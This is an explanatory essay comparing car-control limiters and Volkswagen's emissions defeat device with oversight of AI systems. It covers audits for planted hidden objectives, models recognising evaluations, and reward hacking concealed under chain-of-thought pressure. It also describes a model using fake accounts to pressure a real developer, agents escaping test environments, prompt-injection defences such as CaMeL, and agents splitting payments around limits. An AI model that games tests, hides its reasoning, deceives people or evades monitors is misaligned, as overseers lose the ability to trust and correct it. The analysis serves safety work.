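The 360 changed actions took up only 14.4 seconds of the 10 hours, yet they prevented every crash. Kuutti and colleagues then added the limiter's corrections to the training examples and trained the small network further. The retrained network needed 45% fewer corrections and kept an average gap of 1.99 seconds, up from 1.88 and closer to the two seconds it was meant to copy. They didn't test it without the limiter, so it may still have depended on the limiter to avoid crashes. The larger network needed no corrections, which suggests the small one's main problem was its size.

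The smallest gap also grew, so the retrained network was driving more cautiously. The number of corrections would be weaker evidence of caution if training had penalised them, because a network could learn to stay just outside the braking threshold and receive no corrections, just like one that kept a generous distance. A similar problem arises when developers train language models against a monitor of their written reasoning.

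## Volkswagen's diesel software and learned models with hidden objectives

A network that learns to stay just outside a limiter's threshold can pass a check without doing what the check was for. Volkswagen did this deliberately, for years selling diesel cars whose engine software detected official emissions tests, met the legal limits during them, and let emissions rise on the road. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the US standard, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The engines still responded to the pedal as drivers expected.

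Regulators did not know what Volkswagen's software was doing, but whoever wrote it could have explained it, whereas a learned model can end up with a hidden aim that nobody wrote.

### How the software detected a test

Regulators tested cars on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers on which the driven wheels turn while the car stands still. The driver followed a published pattern of speeds. One American pattern, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 km, with frequent stops. Publishing the pattern makes the test fair and repeatable, but it also lets a manufacturer predict what the car's sensors will register during the test.

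The most detailed public account of the software is *How They Did It*, a 2017 analysis by Contag, Li and other researchers in Germany and California. The cars used a Bosch diesel ECU called the EDC17. The researchers studied Bosch documents that car tuners had traded online, along with copies of the ECU's program, many from Volkswagen's website for repair shops. Bosch wrote the code, and carmakers adapted it by setting constants. The researchers found strong evidence that Bosch had created the feature that detected emissions tests and that Volkswagen had switched it on.

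Bosch's documents call the result of the detection the "acoustic condition". It worked like this:

1. When the engine started, the software turned the condition on if the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 metres. Nearly every start met these requirements.
2. The software then tracked how long the car had been driving and how far it had gone.
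3. It compared the distance with pairs of stored curves. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distance that a car could have covered by that moment in a particular test.
4. If the distance fell outside a pair of curves, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the drive.
5. Once it had ruled out every test, it turned the condition off, and the engine changed to its road settings.

A car on a motorway at 110 km/h covers the full FTP-75 distance in under ten minutes. At that point, a car taking the test would still have more than 20 minutes to go, so the software could tell the two apart early in the drive.

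The curves first appear in a program from May 2007. From 2009, Volkswagen's version had ten pairs of curves, and for three of them the software also checked the steering wheel. If the driver turned the wheel more than 20 degrees for a second, the software ruled out those three tests, because a car on rollers doesn't need to be steered.

The software treated every drive as a test until something ruled that out. If it classified an ordinary drive as a test, the car ran cleaner than Volkswagen wanted. The opposite error could have made the car fail the test. A detector therefore didn't have to be accurate, as long as its errors were of the first kind. In the early 1990s General Motors used a much cruder clue in its Cadillacs. Regulators tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the engine ran a richer, dirtier mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. The company paid an $11 million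 fine.

### What the engine did differently on the road

Diesel engines produce both nitrogen oxides and soot, and some ways of reducing one increase the other. Exhaust gas recirculation feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine, which lowers nitrogen oxides but makes more soot. A filter catches the soot and gradually wears out. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, though it was required to last 120,000. Recirculating less exhaust on the road would make the filter last longer.

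The acoustic condition could change how much exhaust the engine recirculated and how much fuel it injected before the main injection. Some car models also injected urea into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides, and reportedly used less of it outside a test. Contag and colleagues describe the result as two "personalities" taking turns controlling the car.

Adjusting emissions controls to suit the driving conditions is not illegal in itself. Scientific American notes that most cars do it, for example when climbing a steep hill, and that Volkswagen's offence was to use the technique to cheat the certification process. The company admitted that 11 million of its diesels worldwide contained the software.

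### The road measurements

Researchers at West Virginia University raised the alarm in 2014, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Their report, by Thompson, Carder and colleagues, describes how they fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes:

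| Car and exhaust treatment | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the US standard |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a storage catalyst, which traps nitrogen oxides | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW with urea injection | Generally at or below the standard |

Both Volkswagens had met the emissions standard when tested on rollers. The BMW stayed within the limit on the same kinds of route, so road driving in general was unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' high road emissions.

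These measurements showed the excess emissions but not their cause. According to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled nearly 500,000 American cars for repairs. California's regulator, CARB, tested repaired cars and found little improvement. Volkswagen admitted what the software did only after the two agencies refused to approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The EPA issued the notice on 18 September 2015, and CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* announced a separate state investigation.

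### Why a torque monitor would not have noticed

Volkswagen and Bosch had both helped develop the E-Gas torque monitor. Such a monitor could have worked perfectly in all of these cars without registering a fault.

In this example the torque figures are illustrative, the standard of 0.07 grams per mile is the American one, and the road emissions are 40 times that:

| | On the rollers | On the road |
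|---|---|---|
| Driver's request | 100 Nm | 100 Nm |
| Permitted torque | 130 Nm | 130 Nm |
| Estimated torque | 100 Nm | 100 Nm |
| Nitrogen oxides (limit 0.07 g per mile) | 0.05 g per mile | 2.8 g per mile |
| Level 2 fault counter | Zero | Zero |

Level 2 estimates a diesel's torque from fuel pressure and injector times, which don't show how much nitrogen oxide leaves the exhaust pipe. Bosch and Volkswagen had no reason to include nitrogen oxide emissions, because the monitor was meant to prevent unwanted acceleration, and these cars did not accelerate unexpectedly.

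The official nitrogen oxide test took place in a laboratory before the cars went on sale. Unlike a limiter, the test sampled the car's behaviour instead of running all the time, and the car's software could detect when the test was under way. In the terms of Wan and colleagues' observation theorem, a compliant car and one with the cheating software produced the same test results, so a stricter reading of those results could not have told them apart.

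### Reading a program and reading a network

Once researchers had the program, they could search it for the cheat. Contag and colleagues wrote CurveDiff, a tool that searches the code for two lookups that use the same elapsed time, read different curves, and together set a lower and an upper bound on the distance. They ran it on 926 versions of the ECU's program and found possible defeat devices in 406 of them, spanning eight years. The evidence is hard to dispute because the curves closely follow official tests.

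CurveDiff can find only the kind of cheat it was built for. The Fiat 500X used the same Bosch ECU but had no such curves. By reading the documents and the program, the researchers found that it cleaned its storage catalyst less often after the engine had run for 1,600 seconds. They noted that this coincides with the running time of standard emissions tests. Even when code is readable, finding a cheat therefore requires access to the code and a rough idea of what to look for. Regulators had been testing these cars from the outside.

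A neural network has no stored curves for such a tool to find, and its developer may not know that it behaves differently when tested.

### Auditing a model for an objective that somebody planted

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and their collaborators tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. They trained a language model to pursue an objective they had chosen, then asked other teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective (Marks, Treutlein et al., *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

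The objective concerned reward models, which are networks that score a language model's replies during training. A reward model imitates human ratings, but imperfectly, so it may prefer some replies for bad reasons. The researchers invented 52 such flaws. One of them was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. Training then had three main parts:

- The model trained on invented documents that described the flaws.
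- It received further training that rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them.
- It also received training to keep it from revealing the objective when a user asked.

The researchers left the other five flaws out of the second part as a test. The model exploited those as well, although it had never been rewarded for doing so. This suggests that it had acquired a general tendency to do whatever its training text described as scoring highly with reward models, since 47 separate habits would not explain the result.

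Four teams then had up to three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause:

| Teams | Access | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams | The model's weights and its training data, as well as conversation with it | Yes, all three |
| One team | Conversation with the model only | No |

The successful teams searched the training data for suspicious themes and tried to get the model to reveal its objective. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into many components, some of which people can label. Another technique was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation. It revealed more there than in the assistant's replies, where it had learned to conceal its objective.

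The failed team was in roughly the position of an emissions laboratory, which can test a car but can't read its software. One team's failure doesn't show that conversation alone never works. The other three teams had an advantage that real auditors may lack, because their data included documents describing the flaws the model exploited. If an aim arises by accident, as with the accelerometer under a car seat, the training data may not describe it.

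Later work automated the search. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI agent identified the objective planted in the same model in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many attempts. The most direct successor is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained not to reveal it.

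AuditBench weakens the case for inside access. Its automated auditor did best with tools that only converse with the model, particularly ones that use a second model to generate varied questions. Tools for examining the network's insides sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well alone did not make the auditor more successful. Conversation may have worked best because many of the planted behaviours appear in ordinary conversation if an auditor asks about enough subjects. A model that exploits an obscure scoring flaw is harder to catch this way. The experiment also supports the doubt about Marks and colleagues' training documents, because models trained on documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour.

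In all these experiments, the researchers knew what they had planted, so they could check the answers. An auditor who finds nothing in a commercial model can't tell whether the model has no hidden objective or the search missed one.

Auditing may also be getting harder. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how researchers' ability to audit and monitor models would change. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) followed this with measurements in December 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reports that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

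### When a model suspects a test

Volkswagen's software used curves and a steering angle to detect a test, but a language model can sometimes detect one from the text of the task. The scenario may be too tidy, or may offer an unusually convenient chance to misbehave. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can count how often that reasoning mentions that the task might be a test.

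AISI reported on this and related trends in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). One pre-release test put Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 through an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In 96% of the episodes, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The same report says Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

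The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 would behave worse elsewhere. In Volkswagen's software, detecting a test and changing the engine's settings were separate steps that the code connected. A model may write that a scenario looks artificial and then do what it would have done anyway. Researchers would have to show that the suspicion changes the model's actions to establish a counterpart to the defeat device.

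How much the difference matters can be seen from invented numbers. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of episodes when it does not suspect a test and in 0.1% when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation episodes, the evaluation will find a rate of

0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 2% ≈ 0.18%

If it suspects a test in only 10% of episodes in real use, the rate there will be

0.10 × 0.1% + 0.90 × 2% ≈ 1.8%

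The evaluation would then understate the problem by a factor of about ten. But if the model misbehaved equally often whether or not it was suspicious, the 96% would not affect the result.

Anthropic measures something closer to the effect of recognising a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the company's method. An investigator uses tools that examine the network's internal activity, and a judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal signs of recognising a test are connected to a concrete choice by the model. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored that high, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

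cheema's complaint is that this leaves out the size and direction of the effect. The choice in question could be a refusal to do harm, or just a more careful reply. The simplest remedy would be to run matched scenarios with and without the clues that give a test away, and compare how often the model misbehaves in each. There is already some evidence that observation changes what models write. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching, as 凤凰网 also reports. Writing less is a change in behaviour, and an inconvenient one for the monitor, but it is not the same as doing more harm in private.

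A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation of hacking skills, the earlier Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer, who had nothing to do with the evaluation, to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. In its reasoning, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. But it also attacked in many situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Its written suspicion may therefore have been more an excuse for the attack than the cause. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour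 as important evidence even when the model wrote that the situation was not real.

XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from better recognition of tests. A lower rate of misbehaviour in the same test can't show which explanation is right, just as passing another emissions test on rollers could not have cleared Volkswagen.

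### When training puts pressure on written reasoning

Written reasoning is useful to a monitor because a model often mentions a shortcut before taking it. Such shortcuts, which developers call reward hacking, earn a high score without properly doing the task, for example with code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. An obvious way to discourage them is to penalise the model whenever its reasoning discusses one, but Google's figures from one training run show what can go wrong when training puts pressure on the reasoning.

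The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run:

- The frequency of words associated with reward hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61%.
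- Features of its solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the 26% approximates the rise in the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 126 × 0.364 ≈ 46, while the mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The model mostly kept taking shortcuts it had previously discussed but discussed them less, and it took some extra ones without mentioning them.

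In a similar run at Google, after engineers had removed the grader's access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, though two runs are too few to show how large the effect would be in other models.

This could happen without the model planning any deception. If discussing a shortcut lowers a reply's score, a model can avoid the loss by giving up the shortcut or by not discussing it, and only the second option keeps the reward that the shortcut earns. Volkswagen faced a similar choice between reducing emissions everywhere and reducing them only where regulators measured them, but people at the company knowingly chose the second.

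### Measuring the outcome instead of finding the aim

An engineer might reply that this investigation is unnecessary. The controller's aim doesn't matter if a limiter measures the quantity people care about in every condition, without relying on the controller. Wan and colleagues' theorem supports this, since its bound holds whatever the controller's aim.

The emissions scandal also supports this. The West Virginia researchers found the excess emissions without knowing about the acoustic condition. After the scandal broke, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and on average the vehicles emitted more than six times the standard, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Not all of those cars contained Volkswagen's curves. A road test can reveal excess emissions regardless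 of which trick a manufacturer used, or whether it used one at all. CurveDiff, by contrast, found no curves in the Fiat because the car had none.

Regulators drew the same lesson, and the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests designed to look for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. The European Union has required road tests with portable equipment for new models since September 2017. In UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*, Kirill Levchenko, one of Contag's co-authors, concluded, "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore." The ICCT's *Catching Defeat Devices* (2019), by Bernard, German and colleagues, is about using systematic vehicle tests to find suspicious emissions strategies.

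The reply is therefore largely right for nitrogen oxides. A car could carry its own sensor in the exhaust pipe, with a separate processor that restricts the engine's power if average emissions stay too high. This limiter could react late and still be effective. At 40 times the standard, a car uses up its allowance for a 100-mile journey in 2.5 miles, but stopping the excess after ten miles still prevents nearly all the excess pollution that the car would otherwise emit over the following years. In contrast, a limiter can't measure a collision until the harm has happened, so it has to predict the outcome, and its prediction can be wrong in all the ways that affect the checks on learned driving.

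The limiter also has to measure the outcome itself. Many diesels that use urea already have a crude limiter that prevents the engine from restarting when the urea tank is empty. This ensures that there is urea in the tank, but not that the car injects enough of it. A car that injects too little passes this check for longer, because its tank takes longer to empty. The hacking-related words in Google's training run were a similar substitute for the outcome, as are a reward model's scores. Marks and colleagues trained their model to exploit the gap between what a reward model scores highly and what people want.

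Many tasks given to language models have no direct measurement. A developer can check whether a program passes a set of tests, and can keep some tests hidden to catch code written only to pass the visible ones, but this works only for faults the tests cover. It is much harder to measure whether a summary is fair or whether advice serves the person who asked for it. If the developer uses another trained model to grade these, it is also unclear what the grader is really responding to.

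Somebody also has to choose the quantity to measure, and knowing the aim still helps with that choice. Regulators had known for decades that nitrogen oxides were harmful and had a legal limit for them, so they knew what to measure on the road. Nobody unaware of the objective in Marks's experiment would have thought of measuring chocolate in the model's recipes, but the teams that found the objective could have predicted it, along with dozens of other odd behaviors they hadn't yet seen. Engineers can use an audit that uncovers an aim to identify outcomes their limiter fails to measure.

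## Commands given in words: robots and software agents

To decide what a limiter should measure, engineers need to know what the person giving the command wants. This is easy with a pedal, because a lookup table converts its position into a permitted torque. Many newer machines take commands in ordinary language. A person tells a robot to clear the table, or tells a software agent (a language model that can operate other programs) to pay a bill, and a learned model works out what to do. A limiter can still stop the robot from pressing too hard or the agent from spending too much, but engineers have no lookup table of the actions that "clear the table" permits.

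### What a pedal provides and a sentence leaves out

A driver who presses the pedal further is always requesting more power, so an engineer can write a limit that rises with the pedal. The commands "tidy up a bit" and "get rid of all this" can't be placed on a single scale in this way, because they differ in what they refer to as well as in degree.

The pedal also signals continuously, so a driver who dislikes what the car is doing can lift a foot, and the permitted torque soon falls. A command in words is usually given once. The person who asked a robot for a clear table may be in another room when it reaches for something they wanted to keep, and a spoken request has no equivalent of a released pedal for a circuit to detect.

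People also leave out most of what they want, because a human helper would know it. Someone asking for clutter to be thrown out would rarely add "but keep the medicine". Pressing a pedal also leaves out a great deal, such as not hitting the car ahead, but the driver takes care of the rest by steering and braking. When a robot is given a command in words, its model has to fill in whatever the person left out.

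Zheng and colleagues describe a further loss of information inside the machine, which they call the symbolic–physical gap. Software turns camera images into a list of objects, makes decisions about them, and turns the decisions into movement, and information can be lost at each step. For instance, the label "small box" is enough to plan a grip but omits the tablets inside. Zheng and colleagues recommend that each part of the software report its uncertainty, and output "unknown" when necessary, so that later parts don't treat a guess as a fact.

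### The layers of a robot that takes instructions

Google DeepMind's robots use two learned models on top of ordinary control software. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced the newest model for movement in November 2026. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) explains how the previous version, from July, divided the work:

1. A person gives an instruction in words.
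2. A reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER (for "embodied reasoning") observes the room, plans the steps and tracks progress.
3. For each step, it calls on a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into motor commands.

Low-level controllers operate below both models and keep the movement within physical limits. Google DeepMind (2025) lists their traditional tasks as avoiding collisions, limiting contact forces and keeping a moving robot stable. Each type of robot needs its own low-level controllers.

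The reasoning model produces only text. Developers declare the movement model and the robot's navigation functions as "tools", which the reasoning model can call by name (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). At this level, a robot works much like a software agent.

According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot running version 2.5 worked on production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. It picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed. The reasoning model tracked the workflow, and the newer model moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts. If it succeeded in 24 out of 25, its true success rate could still be about 80%.

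This command is nearly as measurable as a pedal's position because the production schedule specifies a part and a container. A scanner could check each result without relying on either model. A request to clear a table is harder to check because it specifies neither a part nor a container.

### Fixed limits and learned judgments

The standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, covers two kinds of limit that a simple program can enforce. Power-and-force limiting caps how hard a robot can press on a person. Speed-and-separation monitoring keeps a moving robot far enough from people to stop before hitting them.

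The required distance is a short calculation. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while its hand moves towards them at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the hand then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop:

1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres

The robot must start reacting when the person is 0.89 metres away. A laser scanner can measure that distance without any learned component.

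Hansen and Xu report that the reasoning model also halted a humanoid robot when someone was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. This stop is useful, but it comes from the same model that directs the robot's work. If the model fails to detect a person, the robot keeps moving. Delay also matters, since one extra second of reaction time would add 2.6 metres to the distance in the example.

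Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the same feature in an earlier version as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model's specification sheet, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), says not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work. Safety guarantees therefore have to come from the layer below the model.

| Question | What answers it | Fixed or learned |
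|---|---|---|
| Is the arm pressing too hard? | Force limit in the robot's controller | Fixed |
| Is a person too close? | Laser scanner and distance rule | Fixed |
| Is a person too close? | Reasoning model's view of the room | Learned |
| Is the request dangerous? | Reasoning model | Learned |
| Is the job finished? | Reasoning model | Learned |

A developer can write "lift nothing heavier than 2 kilograms" into the model's instructions or set the same limit in the arm's controller. Hansen and Xu report that the July model followed physical constraints better than its predecessor, but only the controller setting is a limiter, because it prevents the arm from lifting a heavier load whatever the model outputs.

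The learned judgments were uneven in tests. When Hansen and Xu's team asked the July model to place video frames in one of five stages of a task, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. It did better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds.

Google DeepMind also tested whether models refuse harmful robot commands disguised as normal requests, a judgment that force limits cannot make. 凤凰网 reports that the July reasoning model resisted 82% of them and the newer Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5%, a large improvement. Argon is a separate model from Gemini Robotics 2.5, so its score does not apply to the network that moved the arms at Mercedes.

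Suppose someone asks a robot to clear the table after dinner, and among the plates and empty packets is a torn box with a strip of tablets in it. The robot grips the box with 5 newtons of force, under a limit of 50, and moves at 0.2 m/s, under a limit of 0.5. It waits while a child walks past, then drops the box in the bin. Putting the box on a shelf would have taken the same force and speed, so no limit on either could have kept the robot from throwing away the medicine while still letting it shelve the box.

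Engineers could forbid the robot to throw away medicine, but it would probably take another learned model to recognise the medicine. They could instead use a rule based on position alone, such as never letting the hand open above the bin. This would save the tablets without the need to recognise them, but a person would have to throw away the packets.

According to *The Qualification Doesn’t Transfer*, ISO's 2025 revision of the robot standard dropped the term "collaborative robot" and treats collaboration as a property of the application rather than of the machine. Engineers can assess an application when a robot repeats one job. But a robot that takes spoken requests may carry a sponge after one request and a knife after the next, and a push that is harmless with the sponge could injure someone with the knife.

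### Spending limits and the wrong payee

A software agent acts through tool calls, which are structured messages that make another program send an email, delete a file or pay someone. Tool calls suit a limiter well in one respect, because a program between the agent and the bank can read a payment's amount exactly, whereas a car's limiter has to estimate a gap from noisy sensors.

A limiter that caps each payment at $500 blocks a transfer of $4,900 but allows ten payments of $490, which move the same sum. An agent might do this without trying to cheat, because splitting the payment is an obvious way to finish the job if the bank's program returns an error for the full amount.

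A cumulative limit fixes this. With a limit of $1,000 a day, two payments bring the total to $980, and the limiter blocks a third because the total would reach $1,470. The limiter now has to keep a running total of spending from every card and agent that can draw on the same money. It also needs a monthly limit, because $980 a day adds up to $29,400 in 30 days.

None of these totals shows whether the right person is getting the money. If a fraudster copies a plumber's $180 invoice and changes the account number, the payment looks as harmless as the real one. A list of approved payees would stop the fraud, but it would also stop the first payment to any new plumber. As with the false pedal signals that NASA described, if a limiter cannot tell forged invoices from real ones and lets through 95% of the real ones, it lets through 95% of the forged ones too.

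A counter can track an agent's total payments, but other harms come from combining different steps. An agent may be allowed to read the salary file and to email a supplier, but emailing the file to the supplier would be a leak. An agent with 20 tools can make 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, different sequences of ten calls, so nobody can list the harmful ones in advance.

A single permitted step can also do harm. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, give the example of an agent that has to free disk space on a company's servers. It finds a backup folder named "active", takes the name to mean backups in progress, and deletes the contents, which were the database's only current restore points. The command was correctly written, and the agent was authorised to run it.

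In He and Yu's other main example, an agent fixes a connection fault by opening a database to the whole internet. Engineers could block that with a fixed rule, because the dangerous setting is visible in the request. The backup case is harder to block, since deleting old backups was part of the agent's job and the mistake was about what one word meant.

### CaMeL: a plan, labelled data and a fixed policy

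A fixed program can catch leaks, one kind of harmful combination, if it tracks where each piece of data came from. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues designed such a program, CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), to stop prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as an email.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, explains how it works. Suppose a user writes, "Pay the plumber's invoice that came today and tell my landlord what it cost." CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

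1. A planning model receives the user's request, but not the contents of any email, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs information from an email, a second model reads the email and returns only the requested values. This model cannot call tools or send instructions to the planner.
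4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

In simplified form, the plan might be:

```
invoice = find_email("plumber invoice", today)
amount, account = extract(invoice, "amount", "account number")
pay(account, amount)
send_email(contacts["landlord"], amount)
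```

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox, the system won't forward it, because the plan has no such step and the second model can only fill in the two values. The programmer Simon Willison had proposed separating the models in this way before CaMeL. The hidden text might still make the second model return a false account number, but CaMeL labels the number as coming from an outside email, and a policy can refuse to pay any account number that came from one.

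Two plausible policies would treat the example like this:

| Tool call | Label on the data | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $180 to the account | Account number came from an outside email | Pay only accounts from the user or the address book | Deny |
| Email the amount to the landlord | Only the user and the plumber may read it | Send data only to its permitted readers | Deny |

If the invoice is genuine, both denials are false alarms. The user could approve the two calls by hand, or an engineer could loosen the policies and accept more risk.

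CaMeL has several of the torque monitor's strengths. An engineer can read its policies, and they work with any language model. The interpreter attaches the labels, so the models cannot change them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts the programs and network connections an agent can use. A sandbox that permits email lets an agent send confidential data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can check the data in each message.

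All of this works only if the agent cannot bypass the limiter. That condition failed in 2026, when agents at two laboratories got out of their test environments.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. An agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Some loss is inherent in the design. For example, the planner is not allowed to read the user's to-do list, so it has difficulty planning for a request to "do whatever the first item on my to-do list needs".

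### Successors from 2026

A policy that checks one call at a time may stop a plan halfway, for instance after the agent has cancelled an old booking but before it has made a new one. *CaMeLoT* adds static verification, which checks a plan before it runs. The rules are written in temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. A rule could require the user's approval before any payment.

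Temporal logic can also express liveness, the requirement that something eventually happens, such as sending the message to the landlord. Caps on torque or spending cannot, because a machine that does nothing satisfies every cap. However, CaMeL's plans are awkward to verify in advance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that even restricted Python allows a value's type to change and errors to redirect the program.

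He and Yu instead use learned models as the check. Their agent must describe each proposed change to a company's servers in a fixed format that lists the resources, the operations and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. It also submits the evidence it relied on. A panel of other models, drawn from different model families, then votes on the change. Panel members have roles such as security auditor or database administrator, and some have a veto. Riskier changes need stronger agreement. A fixed program carries out the change only if it receives enough valid signed votes.

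In a test of 500 scenarios, a single model approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%. The typical delay was 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. These results exclude ambiguous scenarios, where interpretation matters most.

As with a second driving program, the improvement depends on the models making different mistakes. Three models that each wrongly approved 18.5% of unsafe changes would unanimously approve about 0.6% of them if their errors were independent, and 18.5% if their errors always coincided. He and Yu therefore require a mix of model families and treat models from the same family as likely to fail together.

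Retries raise the risk further, because the panel judges each proposal separately and has no set of permitted changes fixed in advance. If the panel's errors were independent, an agent that kept submitting new versions of an unsafe change would have a 26% chance of getting at least one approved in 100 attempts. Making those attempts would take only a few minutes.

The panel could recognise that "active" backups are in use, while CaMeL's policies could do so only if an engineer had written a rule for that folder. But the panel's members have to read the agent's explanation and evidence, and He and Yu warn that instructions hidden there could hijack their judgment. A CaMeL policy is less vulnerable to this because it checks labels and does not interpret instructions in the text.

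### The part that turns words into permissions

Engineers wrote the torque monitor's table themselves, but nobody can write such a table for commands given in words. Designers can either set an agent's permissions in advance or have a model work them out from each request.

Permissions set in advance have to cover the agent's whole job. An agent that pays all of a household's bills needs permission to pay any of them, and that permission stays just as broad when the user asks it to pay only the plumber. The limiter would then allow payment of any household bill, just as a throttle cap set at the full 84 degrees would allow any throttle opening.

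A model that reads the request can write a much tighter permission, such as one payment of up to $200 to the plumber's account. A fixed program can enforce this permission exactly, but if the model takes "the plumber" to mean the one from last year, the program will enforce the wrong permission. This is the most important difference from electronic throttle control, where no trained component interprets the driver's pedal input to set the limit.

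CaMeL avoids part of the problem because people write its policies. But a learned model still turns the user's sentence into a plan. If the plan doesn't match what the user meant, the interpreter still runs it, and the policies catch the mistake only if it also breaks a rule about the data.

Wan and colleagues' bound includes the risk that the limiter is wrong about the state of the world. If that state includes the person's intention, misunderstandings add to the risk. A model that misreads one request in 200 has a 39% chance of misreading at least one of 100 requests, if the errors are independent. Engineers can't reduce these errors with a better sensor, as they can with errors in measured distance, because no sensor measures what a person meant.

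Zheng and colleagues accept that models can help draft specifications, but do not think models should give them final approval. They want independent checks that a draft is well formed, that its requirements can all be met together, and that it can be traced back to the original requirements. A permission to pay last year's plumber would pass the first two checks. Tracing it back to the user's sentence would reveal the error only if someone or something interpreted that sentence correctly.

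Using the same model to plan the task and write the permissions adds risk, because one misreading would affect both. Training could also give the model that writes the permissions a hidden objective. If developers rewarded it whenever users did not complain about blocked actions, it might learn to write overly broad permissions.

### Narrow permissions, confirmation and reversible actions

One option is to make the system less general. The robot at Mercedes only had to move brackets from bins to containers, so engineers could limit its reach to that area and check each part. A payment agent could be restricted to paying people in its user's address book. These limits can be enforced without interpreting language, but they remove much of the reason for using language. Someone has to set up each new job, and a household robot allowed to touch only plates cannot clear most of what is on the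 table.

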